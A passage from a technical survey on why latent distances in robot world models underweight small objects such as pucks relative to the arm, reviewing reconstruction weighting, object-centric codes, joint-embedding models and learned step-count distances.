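The planner seeks to minimize the squared latent distance to the goal, ‖z − z_g‖², summed over the predicted steps, where z_g is the code for the goal image paired with itself. Nair, Savarese and Finn trained the model on 100,000 images of a simulated arm moving at random near three blocks and a door. They then gave it goal images for four tasks: pushing one block, pushing two blocks, closing the door and opening it. They judged success by the position of the blocks or the door, so aligning the arm was not enough. Over 200 trials per task, the method succeeded more often than every alternative, including RIG trained on the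 same images. On three of the four tasks, the improvement was 10 to 20 percentage points.

This is the most direct evidence that changing what the decoder reconstructs can help a system that relies on latent distance. Goal-aware prediction outperformed both RIG and a model that plans in the same way but reconstructs whole images. The second is the fairer baseline, because RIG trains a policy instead of planning. But changing the reconstruction target affects both the latent distance and the model's predictions, and the experiments do not show which of the two improved the results. Plotting latent distance against the blocks' true distance from their goals, as Wang and colleagues did for ROLL, would have helped to separate the two effects.

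The difference image doesn't solve the problem of the arm either. If the arm and the puck both have to move to places they don't yet overlap, the arm contributes 2 × 10 to the squared difference and the puck 2 × 0.2, so the ratio is still 50 to 1. Nair, Savarese and Finn expect their method to be less suitable for scenes with moving distractors or changing light, because the model still has to represent them. When the task concerns only the puck, an arm whose pose differs from its pose in the goal image is such a distractor.

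They also applied the idea to recorded videos of real robots. In one example, their model captured the motion of a small spoon that an ordinary video model ignored. But a model that received the goal image and still reconstructed whole frames had an equally low prediction error on these videos. The goal image shows where the spoon will end up, so access to it could explain the improvement without any change to the loss.

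### Weights from a controller or from movement

A working controller's behaviour can indicate which pixels to weight most heavily. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use weights chosen this way to check the safety of controllers that act on camera images. The check requires a network that generates the image a camera would record in a given physical state, and that image has to be accurate mainly where the controller responds to it.

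To find those places, they slide a blank patch across each image and record how much the controller's action changes. A pixel's score ψ is the average change over all the patches that cover it, rescaled so that the scores in each image run from 0 to 1. The pixel's weight is then

w = w_low + (w_high − w_low)ψ.

A tiny object can get the highest weight if covering it changes the controller's action most, without anyone having to describe the object. But the method needs a good controller, and RIG has none when it first trains its VAE. Using RIG's own policy later could make matters worse. If the policy has learned to ignore the puck, covering the puck won't change the policy's actions, so the puck will get a low weight when RIG retrains the encoder.

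Weighting alone also did not make the drawings accurate enough for one controller. On a task where a car must climb a hill, the weighted loss gave about a twentieth of the pixel error of a competing image generator, but the average error in the controller's action was 0.25, not much better than the competitor's 0.31. Geng and colleagues reduced it to about 0.02 by adding a loss on the difference between the actions that the real and drawn images produce. They also found that this loss can be too strong, since raising its coefficient from 0.1 to 100 lowered the action error only from 0.020 to 0.013 while the pixel error grew more than fivefold. These comparisons don't include a version without pixel weights, so they don't show how much the weights helped. The network draws images directly from the physical state and has no latent code, so the study measured image quality and control accuracy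 but no distance to a goal.

The weights could also come from movement. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Intention from Trajectory*, train a robot policy together with a model that predicts the camera image 16 steps ahead. The model works on a grid of codes, one for each small region of the image. Where the current and future codes differ by more than a threshold, the loss can apply a higher weight, and it then divides the total by the sum of the weights. A stationary table gets a low weight without anyone labelling it, but the arm also gets a high weight because it moves in most robot recordings. The threshold is a percentile of the changes in each batch of training images, so large changes caused by the arm can raise it above the change from a faint object.

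Adding future-image prediction to a basic policy raised average success from 91.3% to 93.6% on one simulated benchmark and from 51.2% to 54.8% on another. Ma and colleagues credit the weighted loss, but they compared policies with and without the whole prediction task, so the gain may have little to do with the weights. Their policies learn from demonstrations and do not measure distance to a goal.

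### EVEWorld's test of the weights alone

One study does test weighting separately. In *EVEWorld*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind ROLL) train a model to generate a video of a robot carrying out an instruction, starting from a single image. In such videos, the object the robot handles sometimes vanishes or appears twice. The researchers argue that the ordinary loss does little to prevent this because the object takes up little of the frame, so the rest of the scene dilutes its error.

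To correct this, they paste an extra copy of the object into some training videos and train the model to restore the original. The loss uses the weight map

W = 1 + 2M,

where M is 1 in the regions relevant to the task and 0 elsewhere. These regions include the object's path, the places it moves from and to, the arm, the gripper and the pasted copy. Relevant regions thus count three times as much as the rest.

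*EVEWorld* then rescales the weights to an average of 1, which reduces the effect. If the relevant regions cover a fraction f of the video, their final weight is 3/(1 + 2f). In the designs Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared that tripled the weight, median coverage ranged from 21% to 54%, which gives final weights from about 2.1 down to 1.4. The arm receives the same weight as the object, so the ratio between them does not change.

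The researchers counted how many of 63 generated videos showed the wrong number of objects for at least two consecutive sampled frames. An AI model also judged how often videos followed their instructions across a larger set of 126 tasks.

| Training | Videos with a wrong object count | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 of 63 | 53.6% |
| Threefold weights only | 9 of 63 | 45.0% |
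| Restoration without weights | 4 of 63 | 61.1% |
| Restoration with weights | 3 of 63 | 51.9% |
| Full system, which also matches the object between frames | 1 of 63 | 60.9% |

A difference of two videos is too small to show that the weights did harm, but there is no sign that they help by themselves. Most of the improvement came from the restoration task, probably because a weight can only amplify errors that occur during training. If the model rarely draws a second object when it trains on intact videos, increasing the penalty for doing so changes little. The pasted copies make this error common, so the larger penalty has more effect.

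The choice of region seemed to matter more than the exact weight. In a separate comparison during development, 3.1% of videos had wrong counts when the weighted region covered only the object's path, its start and end points, and the pasted copy. Adding the arm, the gripper and other areas of interaction lowered the rate to 1.9%. Reducing the weight from 3 to 2 in this larger region raised the rate only to 2.1%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain that errors also occur near the gripper and along the arm's path. This supports the concern about weights that follow the object too closely, since a misplaced copy can appear where the true object never goes. These results all concern generated videos, and the study did not measure distance to a goal.

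### Comparing features instead of pixels

A perceptual loss changes which errors count without using a mask or a controller. It passes the original image and the reconstruction through a pretrained network, usually one that has learned to classify photographs, and compares the network's internal features:

‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖²,

where φ(x) stands for the features of image x. For small errors, this behaves like a weighted pixel loss. If J is the matrix that describes how the features respond to small changes in the pixels, the loss is approximately

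(x − x̂)ᵀJᵀJ(x − x̂).

The matrix JᵀJ replaces the weights and also lets errors in neighbouring pixels count together. With a network that responds strongly to edges, the loss will be higher for a missing puck than for a slight change in brightness across the table that has the same squared error.

In *Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss*, Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki (2020) used three image collections to train some autoencoders with a pixel loss and others with a perceptual loss. To test whether the loss changed what the codes contained, they trained separate predictors to classify the images or locate an object from the codes alone. The perceptual loss generally led to more accurate predictions. The largest improvement was in locating the small spacecraft in images from a lunar-landing game, where the error fell by up to a factor of ten.

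Unlike the results on generated images, this result shows that changing the loss can make a small object's position easier to recover from the code. But the game has no robot arm competing with the spacecraft, and the experiment did not measure how much the spacecraft contributed to distances between codes. Like the puck, a robot arm has edges and a distinctive shape, so a perceptual loss may increase the weight of both.

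Later work by some of the same researchers showed that the result also depends on the pretrained network. In *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023) compared 14 pretrained networks, taking features from four layers of each. VGG, an older family of networks, did best in the versions without batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal signals. The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of network. Networks that classified photographs more accurately did not reliably make better losses, and neither did features from later layers. An engineer who uses a perceptual loss therefore avoids labelling the puck but still has to check whether the chosen features respond to it.

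## The case for giving each object its own code

Raising the weight on the puck can bring it into the code, but the puck still shares one vector with the arm, which may fill more of the entries. An object-centric representation instead uses a separate vector for each object. If each vector includes the object's position as coordinates, moving a 20-pixel puck by a tenth of the image's width changes its coordinates as much as moving a 1,000-pixel arm the same distance. The reward can then depend only on the puck's distance from its goal.

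Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, give a second reason for separate vectors. In scenes with three objects, they found that single entries of a VAE's code tracked single coordinates less cleanly than entries of separate object codes did. They suspect that the VAE mixes the coordinates because the coordinates all have the same variance. The linear model does this too, since mixtures of two patterns with equal variance serve equally well as principal components.

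### SMORL, step by step

SMORL (self-supervised multi-object reinforcement learning) replaces RIG's VAE with SCALOR, a model that splits a video into a background and a set of objects. For each object, SCALOR outputs a number for whether the object is present, a "where" code for its position and scale, a depth, and a "what" code of four or eight numbers for its appearance. The decoder draws each object as a small patch and places it at the coordinates in the "where" code, so changing the coordinates moves the patch. It then combines the patches with the background.

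SCALOR first trains on 10,000 images from a random policy. SMORL then fits a distribution to the "where" codes. At the start of each practice episode, SMORL picks one object that SCALOR has detected, keeps that object's "what" code, and samples a new "where" code as the goal. SCALOR also detects the arm, so the arm can be a goal, but never together with a puck.

The policy receives a code for each detected object and a single code for the goal. Because the number of objects can vary, the policy combines the object codes with an attention mechanism, which takes a weighted average based on how well each object matches the goal.

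To compute the reward, SMORL finds the detected object k whose appearance is closest to that of the goal object. The reward is

r = −‖z_k^where − z_g^where‖ if ‖z_k^what − z_g^what‖ < α,

and a fixed penalty otherwise, which discourages the policy from hiding the object. Appearance thus decides which object to measure, while the distance depends only on where it is (and on its apparent size, which is part of the "where" code). SMORL matches by appearance because the policy learned to exploit errors in SCALOR's own tracking.

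SCALOR converts a user's goal picture into a set of object codes. SMORL pursues one code as its goal for a fixed number of steps, then moves on to the next unsolved one, and repeats this until it has solved them all or run out of time. While the puck is the goal, the agent gets no reward for aligning the arm with the goal picture.

### Results on pushing and rearranging

Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared SMORL with RIG and Skew-Fit on two simulated tasks, each with one or two pucks and five random seeds. They measured the pucks' average distance from their goals at the end of the episode. SMORL did about as well as the best baseline in the simpler task, where the pucks start at fixed places in front of the arm. It did clearly better than both baselines in the other task, where the pucks start at random places and the arm has to rearrange them. With two pucks in that task, RIG had not improved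 after a million steps, while SMORL was still improving.

SMORL still performed much worse than a policy that received the true coordinates. Zadaianchuk and colleagues suggest that SCALOR handles hidden objects poorly, so part of the scene can be missing from the policy's input. They suspect that noisy codes, missed detections and wrong matches also contribute to the gap. They expect that a policy with memory or a better scene model would narrow it, but they tested neither.

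### Separate codes or separate goals?

SMORL gives each object its own code and also pursues one object at a time. To isolate the effect of pursuing one object at a time, Zadaianchuk and colleagues gave SMORL the true coordinates and identity of every object. They compared it with an ordinary policy that received all the coordinates in one vector and had to bring all the objects to their goals together. The two systems performed similarly with two objects. With three or four, SMORL still made progress, but the ordinary policy failed to rearrange any of them, even after an extensive search for good settings.

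Better codes cannot explain SMORL's advantage with three or four objects, because those experiments used no image encoder. But taking objects in turn helped little when there were only two. The image experiments used at most two pucks, so SMORL's lead over RIG and Skew-Fit there probably comes mainly from the codes and the reward computed from them.

The true-state experiment also changed the policy network, and later work suggests that this change mattered more than the separate goals. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, trained a policy that attends to all objects and all goals together. With true coordinates, it placed three cubes correctly in 97.8% of episodes, compared with 93.2% for their version of SMORL. When the three goals were next to each other, the figures were 96.3% and 71.6%. A policy with a suitable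 network can therefore pursue several goals at once, and pursuing them one at a time becomes a handicap when moving one object disturbs another.

Haramati and colleagues also trained a policy on the single-vector code of a VAE, as RIG does, but computed the reward from true positions. The policy learned to push one cube but learned nothing with two or more. Because the reward was exact, a misleading latent distance can't explain the failure. Either the code omitted the cubes' positions or the policy could not extract them.

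### A reward computed from particles

Haramati and colleagues use a different object-centric model, Deep Latent Particles, which represents an image as a set of small regions called particles. Each particle has coordinates, a size, a depth, a transparency and a code for its appearance. To compute a reward from images, they match each particle in the current image to the goal particle that looks most similar, and each goal particle to the most similar current one. They then average the distances between the matched particles' coordinates.

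The arm has particles too, so they trained a small classifier to discard them. This took 20 labelled images and five minutes of labelling.

The table shows how often each system placed all the cubes correctly.

| System | Input | Source of reward | Two cubes | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haramati and colleagues | Images | True positions | 96.8% | 91.9% |
| Haramati and colleagues | Images | Particles | 76.5% | 58.0% |
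| SMORL | True positions | True positions | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| SMORL | Images | Particles | 83.8% | 50.9% |

The first two rows use the same codes as input and differ only in the reward. The codes contained the cubes' positions accurately enough for the policy to place three cubes in 92% of episodes, but computing the reward from the same kind of codes cut this to 58%. Haramati and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the particles and to occlusion, since adding cubes makes it more likely that one is hidden. Explicit coordinates remove the bias towards large objects but do not guarantee a reliable distance.

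Matching by appearance also fails when objects look alike. The particle encoder represented unfamiliar colours as the nearest familiar one (for example, brown as green), so two different cubes could end up with the same appearance, making the goal ambiguous. Like the distance between mask centroids, this distance ignores rotation.

Giving each object its own code allows the number of objects to change. When a policy trained on three cubes with the true reward was given six, it placed 83% of the cubes, and it placed all six in 40% of episodes.

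### Whether a small object gets a code at all

The main objection to object-centric codes is that the models usually learn to find objects by reconstructing images. SCALOR and Deep Latent Particles both minimise a reconstruction loss plus a penalty, as a VAE does. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), the basis of most recent systems, the only training signal for discovering objects is the mean squared error of the rebuilt image. Its codes, called slots, compete for regions of the image, and each slot is updated from the regions it wins. A decoder then draws a picture and a mask for each slot and blends them. If a puck is so small that leaving it out barely raises the error, training does little to make any slot represent it.

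The running example gives a rough idea of how much an object code helps. Suppose the puck is equally likely to be in any of m separate places. Without a code for its position, the best reconstruction leaves an average squared error of nc²(1 − 1/m). Specifying the place exactly costs ln m nats. The code is therefore worthwhile if

nc²(1 − 1/m)/(2s²) > β ln m.

For the 20-pixel puck, nc² is 0.2. For the puck to get a code, βs² has to be below about 0.039 with ten places and about 0.021 with a hundred. A linear VAE needs values below 0.02 and 0.002, respectively, because it splits the puck's variance among many patterns. A code with explicit coordinates can therefore represent a small object using less information, although a deep VAE could learn a similarly compact code. The estimate leaves out the information needed to encode the puck's presence and appearance, and including it would make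 the condition harder to meet. Because the formula still contains nc², an object's area affects whether it gets a code, though it no longer affects the object's share of the distance.

The evidence on object size is mixed. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (Weis, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) tested SCALOR and three other models on videos of simple moving shapes. Three of the four, including SCALOR, were not sensitive to object size. This is the best evidence against the objection, but shapes in plain, distinct colours may be far above the threshold even when they are small. SCALOR also missed 21% and 22% of the objects in two of the data sets, compared with 2% in the simplest one. Objects in those two data sets varied more in size, but also in colour and orientation, so size may not be the reason.

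Results with slots on more complex images support the objection. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) reports that its method fails on extremely small objects because the background absorbs them before they get a slot. *Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024), whose method chooses the number of slots for each image, reports weak results on dense small objects. It attributes these results to training on a pretrained network's features instead of pixels. Using more slots finds more small objects but also splits large ones.

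One possible remedy is to show the model each image at several sizes, so that a small object appears at a scale the model handles well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-Scale Fusion for Object Representation* that this improved several leading methods on standard benchmarks.

The most direct evidence comes from a robot scene. In *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy*, Goswami, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) trained slots to reconstruct pretrained features and found that small cubes often merged into the robot or the background. They solved this by training the slots with masks from SAM2, a pretrained segmentation network, that marked which patches belonged to which object. The system therefore no longer discovers objects by reconstruction alone. Like masking, it depends on someone or something having already picked out the cubes.

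Once the cubes had their own slots, the choice of distance made a large difference. Goswami and colleagues planned towards a goal image using either the distance between whole-image codes or the distance between the objects' slots alone, which left out the robot and background. The system placed all three cubes in 29% of episodes with the object distance, compared with 3% with the whole-image distance. The gain may not come entirely from excluding the robot, because separate slots also let the planner deal with one cube at a time.

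### Planning with slots learned from pixels

Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, used no masks. They trained four slots by reconstructing pixels, and trained a model to predict how actions change those slots. A planner matches each predicted slot to its closest counterpart in the goal image, then minimises the sum of the squared distances between them. Every slot has the same number of entries, so the large arm gets no more of them than a small object does. But the entries are learned features rather than coordinates, so moving the arm and a small object by the same amount may not change their slots equally.

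On Stack and Square, the two harder of four simulated tasks, the system succeeded in 42% and 22% of 50 episodes, compared with 20% and 4% when it used a single code for the whole scene. But the planner starts from the actions of a policy trained on demonstrations, and with object codes this policy alone reached 36% and 18%. The object codes therefore helped mainly as input to the policy. Planning by latent distance added only three successes on Stack and two on Square.

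Spieler and colleagues also compared the slots' masks instead of the slots themselves. Success fell to 30% and 10%, which they attribute to a bias towards the background and larger objects. A squared difference between masks counts pixels, so the distance again depends on object area, even though each object has its own code.

Particle models are no longer limited to simulated scenes. *Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finds keypoints, boxes and masks in real-world videos without labels. The paper uses this model to imitate demonstrations towards a given goal, which requires no reward based on distance.

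### Causal-JEPA: predicting one object from the others

A model can have a separate code for each object and still learn little about how the objects affect one another, because it can often predict each object's next position from that object's own past. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Causal-JEPA*. Their predictor receives the object codes, called slots, from a frozen encoder. During training, they hide some objects' slots in every frame of the recent past except the earliest, which identifies each hidden object. The predictor has to fill in the hidden slots from the other objects, the actions and the robot's own state, and also predict all future slots. This is joint-embedding training, since the predictor predicts codes from codes and never rebuilds an image.

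The planning test was Push-T, in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target pose. A model that works on 196 patches per image succeeded in 91.3% of episodes. Replacing the patches with slots, each meant to encode one object, reduced success to 60.7%. Switching to a joint-embedding predictor raised it to 76.0%, and then hiding objects during training raised it to 88.7%. The final system used about 1% as many input numbers as the patch model and planned 50 episodes in 673 seconds instead of 5,763.

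Object codes alone made planning worse, while the full method planned nearly as well as the patch model with much less computation. The experiment is a weak test of the small-object problem because the block is large and the usual success criterion for Push-T includes the pusher's position. The planner also minimised a separate objective term for the robot's own state.

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) later questioned why hiding objects had helped. They repeated the experiment with two slot encoders. VideoSAUR, which Causal-JEPA originally used, often splits objects between slots or mixes them with the background, while SlotContrast separates them cleanly. The table gives success rates on Push-T.

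| Slot encoder | Robot's own state as input | No objects hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

Hiding objects helped only with the weaker encoder, and only when the model also received the robot's state. With good slots, the plain predictor did as well as the full Causal-JEPA method. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that hiding objects compensates for poor slots, and Nam and colleagues name the quality of the slot encoder as a limit on their method. Both encoders learn their slots by reconstructing pretrained features, so Causal-JEPA removes reconstruction only from the predictor. An object that the encoder gives no slot is still missing from the predictor's input.

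Standard measures of slot quality may not show that an encoder has missed a small object. On Push-T, planning success rose with a score for how well the slots separate objects (a correlation of 0.96). But on a task with a robot arm and a small cube, the scores were high from the start, and better slots soon stopped improving success. Nazirjonov and colleagues explain that the scores cover the whole scene, so they depend mostly on the large, easily separated arm and little on the cube. An engineer who chose an encoder by these scores could pick one that separates the arm well but misses the cube.

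## The case for dropping reconstruction or the Euclidean distance

Causal-JEPA still relies on reconstruction for its slots, but other researchers train the encoder itself without a reconstruction loss, so pixel errors no longer determine what it encodes. A second group instead replaces the Euclidean distance with a learned estimate of how many steps the robot needs to get from one scene to another.

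### Predicting codes from codes

Joint-embedding training starts with two related images x and y, such as consecutive camera frames or two altered copies of one photograph. An encoder f turns both into codes. A predictor g then estimates the second code from the first, often with extra information c such as the robot's action. The loss is the distance between the estimate and the actual code,

d(g(f(x), c), f(y)),

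and there is no decoder. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives the usual argument for this. Predicting pixels uses up capacity on texture and lighting, whereas predicting codes lets the encoder discard whatever is unpredictable.

The encoder can also minimize the loss by giving every image the same code, which makes the codes useless. Researchers call this collapse, and every joint-embedding method needs a way to prevent it. One way is to require the codes to vary by a fixed amount in every direction.

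That requirement almost removes object size from the loss. Suppose one entry of the code follows the puck and has a variance of 1. Its prediction error is the share of that variance that the predictor can't explain, however many pixels the puck covers. Size matters only through camera noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 per pixel, it makes up 0.2% of the variance of an entry that follows the 20-pixel puck and 0.004% of the variance of one that follows the 1,000-pixel arm. Both shares are too small to matter much. A linear VAE with βs² = 0.2, by contrast, omits the same puck altogether. This is the best argument for dropping reconstruction, but whether the code includes a factor then depends mainly on how predictable the factor is, and the arm is very predictable.

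### When the irrelevant features are large

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim et al., 2025) derives exact solutions for linear encoders trained by reconstruction and by joint embedding. It models images as containing important features and irrelevant ones, where the irrelevant ones are Gaussian noise drawn independently for each image. Training uses augmentations, which are random changes that should leave an image's meaning intact. The reconstruction encoder receives an augmented image, and its decoder has to rebuild the original. The joint-embedding encoder receives two augmented copies of an image and has to give them similar codes, while keeping the entries of the code uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1.

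The augmentations can include noise of the same kind as the irrelevant features, scaled by a factor α. At α = 1, they vary those features as much as the data do. Van Assel and colleagues calculate how large α must be for the encoder to ignore the irrelevant features, given unlimited data. Take one important feature with variance L, one irrelevant feature with variance N, and other augmentations that add variance t to the important feature only. The conditions then reduce to

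- reconstruction: α² > N(L + t)/L² − 1
- joint embedding: α² > t/L.

Only the condition for reconstruction contains N. If the important feature is the puck (L = 0.2, t = 0.05) and the irrelevant one is the change in lighting from the earlier example (N = 0.92), reconstruction needs α above 2.2, so the augmentations must exaggerate the lighting changes to more than twice their natural size. Joint embedding needs α above only 0.5. If N were 0.05, reconstruction would need no matching augmentation, while joint embedding would still need α above 0.5. The two conditions are equal when N = L, so joint embedding needs a strictly weaker match when the irrelevant feature has more variance than the important one, and reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant feature has less.

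Experiments with deep networks on photographs are consistent with this. When Van Assel and colleagues raised the severity of image corruptions from the lowest level to the highest, classification accuracy fell by an average of 25% for a network trained to rebuild hidden parts of images, and by 11% and 12% for two joint-embedding networks.

In a robot scene, flickering light, camera noise and a video playing behind the table all resemble irrelevant features in this sense, but the arm does not. The noise in the theorem is new in every image, whereas the arm's pose carries over from one frame to the next and responds to the robot's actions. Common augmentations such as cropping and colour changes also leave the arm in the same pose in both copies, so encoding it helps to match them. The arm would be irrelevant only if the augmentations redrew it in random poses and left the puck alone. The theorem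 therefore supports joint embedding when lighting outweighs the puck, but not when the arm does.

### A comparison from 2021

An encoder can also learn what to ignore directly from pairs of images. *Comparing Reconstruction- and Contrastive-based Models for Visual Task Planning* (Chamzas, Lippi et al., 2021) evaluated seven models on rearranging boxes with a real robot and rearranging objects on a simulated shelf. Viewpoints changed between images, and some images contained distracting objects. Three of the models (principal components, a plain autoencoder and a VAE) learned from single images. The other four also used pairs of images labelled as showing the same arrangement or arrangements one action apart. Their contrastive losses pull the codes of matching images together and push other codes apart. Only two of these four kept a decoder.

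Models that used the labels, such as those with a contrastive loss alone, planned better than models trained only to reconstruct. But training with the labels teaches the encoder which changes matter, so removing the decoder does not explain the whole advantage. If matching pairs also showed the arm in different poses, the same loss would teach the encoder to ignore the arm.

### World models without a decoder

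Recent systems learn from recorded images and actions, without such labels. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together. The encoder compresses each camera image into a code of 192 numbers, and the predictor estimates the next code from recent codes and actions. The loss is the squared prediction error plus a term that prevents collapse by pushing the distribution of codes towards a standard normal in every direction.

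To reach a goal image, a planner samples 300 action sequences and predicts the final code for each. It keeps the 30 sequences whose final codes have the smallest squared latent distance to the goal's code, samples new ones around them, and repeats this up to 30 times. The distance therefore matters as much here as in RIG.

On Push-T, the block-pushing task from the Causal-JEPA tests, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of episodes. PLDM, an earlier model trained from pixels without a decoder, reached 78%, and DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a frozen pretrained network, reached 92%. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a simulated arm. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, its success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that the loss made the encoder store visual details that are useless for control. The result is tentative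 because the success rate with reconstruction had a standard deviation of 7.5 points and the test covered a single task with a large block.

Probes give more direct evidence about a smaller object. A linear probe on the code of the cube scene recovered the cube's position with a correlation of 0.997, slightly above the 0.991 for the gripper. It barely recovered the cube's rotation, with a correlation of 0.06, and a nonlinear probe reached only 0.16. If the cube's faces look alike, a quarter turn leaves the image unchanged, which would explain part of the poor result for rotation. Encoders trained by reconstruction also capture position before rotation. The recordings came from a program that picks up the cube and puts it down elsewhere, so the cube moved far more than a puck does when an arm moves at random.

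The planning tests are weaker evidence that the distance follows the object, because each goal image came from 25 steps later in the same recording. Sakib and colleagues found that even a distance dominated by the arm can work for goals about that close.

### Codes that contain the object and distances that ignore it

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, compared LeWorldModel's latent distances with the true distances between states. When they ranked pairs of images by each distance, the correlation between the rankings was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on the cube task. Yet linear probes explained at least 96% of the variance in the positions of the block and the cube.

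The term that prevents collapse may contribute to this. Hu and colleagues show that a direction in the code contributes twice its variance to the average squared distance between two random images. If training gives all 192 directions the same variance, an object whose position occupies two of them accounts for about 1% of that average. A VAE can leave useless entries inactive, but LeWorldModel's loss requires every direction to vary.

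Hu and colleagues propose SCALE, which adds a training loss term that rewards correlation between latent and true distances. For comparison, they trained a version with an extra network that predicts the true state from the code. The extra network improves what a probe can recover but doesn't directly change the distance. The success rates below are averages over five planning budgets.

| Model | Push-T: rank correlation | Push-T: success | Cube: rank correlation | Cube: success |
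|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.13 | 63.9% | 0.00 | 64.3% |
| With state prediction | 0.18 | 69.1% | 0.03 | 68.4% |
| With SCALE | 0.77 | 68.3% | 0.56 | 70.8% |
| DINO-WM | 0.70 | 51.7% | 0.46 | 62.5% |

SCALE improved success on all five tasks in the study. But state prediction helped about as much on Push-T while barely changing the correlation. DINO-WM had a high correlation but the lowest success, probably because its predictions of future codes on Push-T were much less accurate. SCALE's clearest advantage over state prediction came in a navigation task where only the agent moves. The correlations don't isolate the object either, because the true state includes the pusher's position on Push-T and the gripper's on the cube task. SCALE also needs true states from a simulator and someone to choose which variables count.

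A joint-embedding code may also fail to track an object. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while a red ball moves only when the agent acts on it. The task is to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. Latent distance had a rank correlation of 0.40 with differences in the white ball's position and almost exactly zero with differences in the red ball's. Planning failed. The model had not collapsed, since its codes varied widely from image to image.

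Zhu and colleagues conclude that the encoder left out the red ball's position. The correlation alone does not prove this, since Hu and colleagues found similar correlations for positions that a probe could read. Either way, training produced a distance that was insensitive to the one object the agent had to move. To fix this, Zhu and colleagues add a small network that has to recover the objects' positions or bounding boxes from the code during training. This substantially raised planning success, but someone has to specify which objects the network should locate.

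A model trained partly by reconstruction can preserve more about an object than one trained without it. *Underwater C3-JEPA* (2026) compares LeWorldModel with a model for underwater salvage robots whose object slots learn partly by reconstruction, both trained on the same recordings. Probes on the slot model's code had about half the error of probes on LeWorldModel's for the target's rotation, and about a quarter less error for its relative position. The slot model also had weak supervision about the objects, so the comparison does not show how much reconstruction contributed.

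### Learning the arm first

The common objection to joint embedding is that an arm is easy to predict, because the robot knows its own actions and those actions largely determine where the arm will be in the next frame. A puck is just as easy to predict while it lies still, but its motion after a collision depends on exactly where and how the arm hits it. An encoder that favours predictable features could therefore represent the arm in detail and the puck's motion poorly. The experiment with two balls shows that training doesn't always favour what the agent controls, but it gives no reason to expect training to favour the object the task involves.

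Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on a much larger scale in *RoboJEPA*. They kept a pretrained video encoder frozen and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. In simulation, the models began to control the arm at about 10²⁰ training operations, to move it while holding an object at about 3 × 10²⁰, and to avoid an obstacle at about 10²¹. No model could push an object towards its target until about 10²².

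In the pushing task, the arm started in the same pose as in the goal image, so the two images differed only in the object's position and aligning the arm could not help. All the models used the same encoder, so the smaller ones cannot have failed because the code omitted the object. They failed because their predictors had not learned how pushing moves it, which shows that an object can be present in the code and still not affect a plan.

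On a real arm with a single goal image, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking and placing. Zholus and colleagues recorded the goal images by placing the object by hand where the gripper could grasp it and then running a preset arm motion, so matching the arm's pose often helped, as it did in GoalLadder.

Newer designs change the training signal or the planner. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a policy and the predictor through the same encoder. If the recorded actions depend on where the object is, training the policy to imitate them makes the encoder more likely to represent the object. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several models that predict over longer and longer periods, which addresses distant goals but not what to encode.

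### Counting steps to the goal

The second proposal measures distance to the goal by the number of steps the robot needs to reach it. In the earlier example, a misplaced arm added 2 to the latent distance and a misplaced puck added only 0.1. But the robot needed 5 steps to align the arm, and about 35 to deliver the puck and bring the arm back. By this measure, the misplaced puck is about seven times as far from the goal as the misplaced arm, because the arm is easy to control.

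Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, learn such a distance from recordings of random movements. A network Q takes the current image s, an action a and a goal image g. The reward is 1 if the next image s′ is the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Training moves Q(s, a, g) towards 1 in the first case and towards

γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)

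in the second, where the maximum is over the next action a′ and γ is a discount factor below 1. If the shortest route takes d more steps after action a, the correct value is γᵈ, so d = log Q / log γ. With γ = 0.95, a goal 5 steps away has a value of 0.77 and one 35 steps away a value of 0.17. The maximum lets the network combine parts of different recordings, so it can learn a short route that no single recording contains. Simply predicting the number of steps between two recorded images would often overestimate the distance, because the robot was wandering.

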